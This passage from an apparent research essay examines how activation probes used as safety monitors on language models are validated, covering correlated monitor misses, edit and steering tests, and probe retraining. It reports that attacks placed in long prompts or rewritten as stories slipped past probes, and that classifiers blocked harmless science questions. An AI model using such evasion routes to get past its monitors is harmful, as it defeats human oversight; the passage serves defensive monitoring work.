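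None of these documents appears to report how scores from differently named probes correlate, though they compare harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless lookalikes, such as questions about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, compared with 0.7% of ordinary requests. But they chose the probe's threshold on validation data that contained no such lookalikes. Their error formula also gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a lookalike. That is reasonable for a product, where ordinary requests are far more common, but it does little to favor probes that can tell attacks from security work. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did, which would be consistent with a probe that partly responds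 to the topic.

### What a second alarm adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%. More generally, if the monitors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their misses correlate at $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of the requests, or 100 out of 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%, or 640 out of 10,000. In that case, each monitor misses 64% of the requests that the other misses.

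The correlation here is between misses, and the correlation between scores is usually higher. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution among harmful requests and correlate at 0.6, about 3.9% of those requests get past both monitors. The scores would have to correlate at about 0.87 for that share to reach 6.4%. Counting joint misses directly is therefore safer than inferring them from a score correlation. Among 500 harmful requests, a team should expect about 5 joint misses if the monitors are independent and 32 if their misses correlate at 0.6.

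When a system blocks every request that either of two monitors flags, independent monitors block more harmless requests than identical ones. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, two independent monitors together block almost 2%, while two identical ones block 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues have the best published evidence that a deployed probe adds information to other monitors. They compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. They chose the weights on the test data, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights worked nearly as well for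 the probe and classifier. All of these monitors target the same kind of harm, though, so the gain comes from using different methods. Two probes with different names that read the same layer of the same model might not produce that gain.

A wrong name can also lead to the wrong response. A platform might warn any user whose message is flagged by a "toxicity" probe. Someone writes, "A man on the bus called me a terrorist because I'm Muslim. How do I report him?" In Klein's tests, accurate toxicity probes trained on skewed data often scored harmless mentions of Muslims above toxic comments that mentioned no such group. A probe like that could flag this message, and the platform would warn the victim. The platform would not have attached a warning to the probe if it had been named "mentions a minority".

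Milder responses have drawbacks too. When Anthropic audited Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, cyber alarms switched the conversation to one older model and biology alarms switched it to another. These switches made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the replacement model could be less well aligned.

### A procedure for a pair of probes

The steps below combine Campbell and Fiske's comparisons with Klein's edits and the steering tests. The example uses a toxicity probe and a harmfulness probe, which nobody appears to have compared in print. The sample sizes are rough.

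1. Name each construct and its nearest rival, and write down a definition of each. Two people then label about 50 requests using only these definitions. If they often disagree, or can't think of a request that has one property without the other, the team has nothing to test a probe against yet.

2. Collect examples of every combination. A polite request for a phishing email is harmful but not toxic, and an abusive message asking how to reset a password is toxic but harmless. With 200 requests in each of the four groups, a team can estimate a correlation near zero to within about 0.14. The step fails if one group is nearly empty or comes from a single dataset, because a probe could then succeed by recognising the dataset. The probes shouldn't choose the examples either. To test Fable 5.1's safeguards on vulnerability finding, Anthropic sampled traffic using its monitoring probes and had a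 language model grade it. Requests that those probes overlooked would never have reached the test.

3. Obtain at least two unlike measures of each concept. Human ratings on a graded scale, for all 800 requests, are the obvious companion to a probe. A text classifier trained on other people's labels would make a useful third measure. The danger is shared ancestry. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so agreement between that classifier and the probe would mostly show that the training had worked.

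4. Estimate reliability. The team trains each probe twice, on separate halves of the training data, and has two people rate each request. It then calculates agreement within each of the four groups, since any two probes that separate the groups will agree well across all 800 requests. If the toxicity probe agrees with its twin no better than with the harmfulness probe, the two names are already in doubt. If it barely agrees with its twin at all, a low correlation with harmfulness means very little.

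5. Compute the matrix within groups. This needs the graded ratings, and the comparisons are the same as in the invented matrix for harm, refusal and toxicity. The toxicity probe fails if it follows rated harm as closely as rated toxicity, or if it scores polite phishing requests above abusive password questions. The team can count joint misses on the same data.

6. Compare nuisance edits with placebo edits. About 100 requests for each kind of edit would do, with raters confirming that only the intended property changed. Adding "you useless machine" to a harmless question changes its toxicity, while replacing "my password" with "my ex's password" can change its harmfulness. A harmfulness score that moves clearly more after an insult than after a neutral synonym has failed. The team should look at the size of each change as well as the average, because rises and falls can cancel, as they did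 in Klein's restaurant reviews.

7. Intervene on each direction. The team steers along and ablates both directions on a few hundred prompts, measures both behaviours, and repeats the test with random and reversed directions. If steering toxicity changes judgments of harm about as much as it changes insults, the directions may share a signal, although a causal link could also produce that result. An unexpected sign is harder to interpret. Anthropic found that strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made Mythos Preview stop hunting for credentials. The feature may represent danger correctly and make the model more cautious.

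8. Repeat the checks after every model update. The team runs the same 800 requests through the new model and adds requests that the new model handles badly. The failure to look for is one that ordinary accuracy hides, where the AUROC stays high while the response to edits grows or the correlations within groups rise. A probe reads one model's activations, so a new model often needs a new probe, which has to earn its name again.

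Running another probe is much easier than checking it. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) describes classifiers that reuse a model's stored calculations, so each additional classifier adds less than 1% overhead. However, ten scores make 45 pairs, and testing every pair fully would require a lot of labelling. A team could start by testing each concept against the one most similar to it, then add the pairs whose scores correlate most in its own traffic.

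### Detect, steer and silence

An informal proposal for validating safety directions has three requirements: the direction should detect a behaviour on new data, adding it should change the behaviour, and ablating it should make the behaviour rarer. The third requirement, called silencing, is included because adding a direction strongly enough can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction.

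A direction can pass the first two tests and fail the last. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation exceeds 1, and the second coordinate reflects something irrelevant, such as formality. Harmless prompts average (0, −10) and harmful ones (2, −4). The difference of means is (2, 6), which separates the two averages. Adding it to the harmless average gives (2, −4), so the model refuses. But ablating the direction turns both averages into (3, −1), so the model refuses in both cases. The direction mixes the real refusal signal with a large amount of formality, and removing this mixture raises the first coordinate instead of lowering it.

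The proposed remedy is to remove the direction of greatest variation within each class before taking the difference of means. If this changes the difference-of-means direction a lot, the team uses the new direction instead of the original. It then ablates the chosen direction and accepts it only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero.

The author tested the proposed method on only two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy, in four families of models. The cutoff for "changes a lot" came from the same data, and the author is least confident that this cutoff will carry over to other behaviours. Later layers can also rebuild a signal after ablation, so ablating a direction may not eliminate any signal even if the direction matters. The method covers only linear directions.

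The three tests are also insufficient for discriminant validity, because they all concern a single behaviour. A pure harmfulness direction could pass them as a refusal direction, so the tests would have to include a rival behaviour. The tests are stricter than some monitors need, however, because a probe can correctly detect a property of a request even if the model doesn't use that property.

### After a failed check

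When a system blocks harmless requests, a team should first check whether the threshold is the cause. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block some requests that it would rather allow, and calls this a safety margin. Moving the threshold changes how many harmless requests the system blocks, but it can't separate them from harmful requests if the harmless ones score higher. In that case, the team has four main options.

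It makes sense to merge two scores if they respond to the same edits and agree with each other about as well as each agrees with a second version of itself. Their average is a better measure than either score alone. If each score has a reliability of 0.8 and they differ only by independent errors, the average has a reliability of 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89. The merged score counts as one alarm, even if the dashboard previously showed the two scores separately.

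It makes sense to rename a probe when it measures something useful that its name doesn't describe. For example, the refusal probe in the invented matrix would be better called a harmfulness probe if retraining didn't help. The team then also has to change any response it had attached to the old name.

Retraining is worth trying when the edits or the mixed groups point to the training data. Fable 5's biology safeguards are an example from deployment. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's accuracy on *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted the safeguards' refusals as wrong answers. Since the model's launch, Anthropic has rewritten the definitions behind its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the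 classifier still generally caught harmful content. Such a check needs new examples, because the ones that exposed the fault have already influenced the repair. For a linear probe, the corresponding remedies are Klein's balanced training and concept erasure.

The team can also keep both scores purely for prediction, since two probes that each mix harm with topic may still catch more attacks together than either does alone. The team should then show that gain on new data, combine the scores into one decision, and stop telling reviewers that a request was "both harmful and toxic" because both scores were high.

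### When prediction is enough

A company that only wants to stop its model from giving dangerous help may not need these checks. Kramár and colleagues chose among probes by their errors, and the best performed nearly as well as a language-model classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their production system about 198,000 times, and the attackers found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. Neither team had to establish what its probe measured. Contamination can also help, since a probe that partly responds to cyber vocabulary will catch more attacks as long as attackers use that vocabulary.

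Broad testing can also find faults that a debate about constructs might miss. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues found that the simplest linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts.

I think this argument succeeds when every alarm leads to the same response and the test data include lookalikes, attacks and the kinds of traffic the system will receive.

 

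The first stage of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards nearly meets these conditions, because an alarm there only sends the exchange to another classifier. If the probe flags an exchange for the wrong reason, the main consequence is some extra computation.

A probe needs more than predictive accuracy once people rely on its name as a description of what it measures. They do this when different alarms trigger different responses, when a developer reports that a new model is "less toxic", or when a reviewer treats two high scores as separate reasons to suspend an account. They also do it when they have to guess how a probe will behave in untested conditions. The selected Gemini probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, but 42.5% after a language model had rewritten such attacks as stories. A team that knew its probe relied on hacking vocabulary could have predicted that it would miss more attacks in stories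 without those words.
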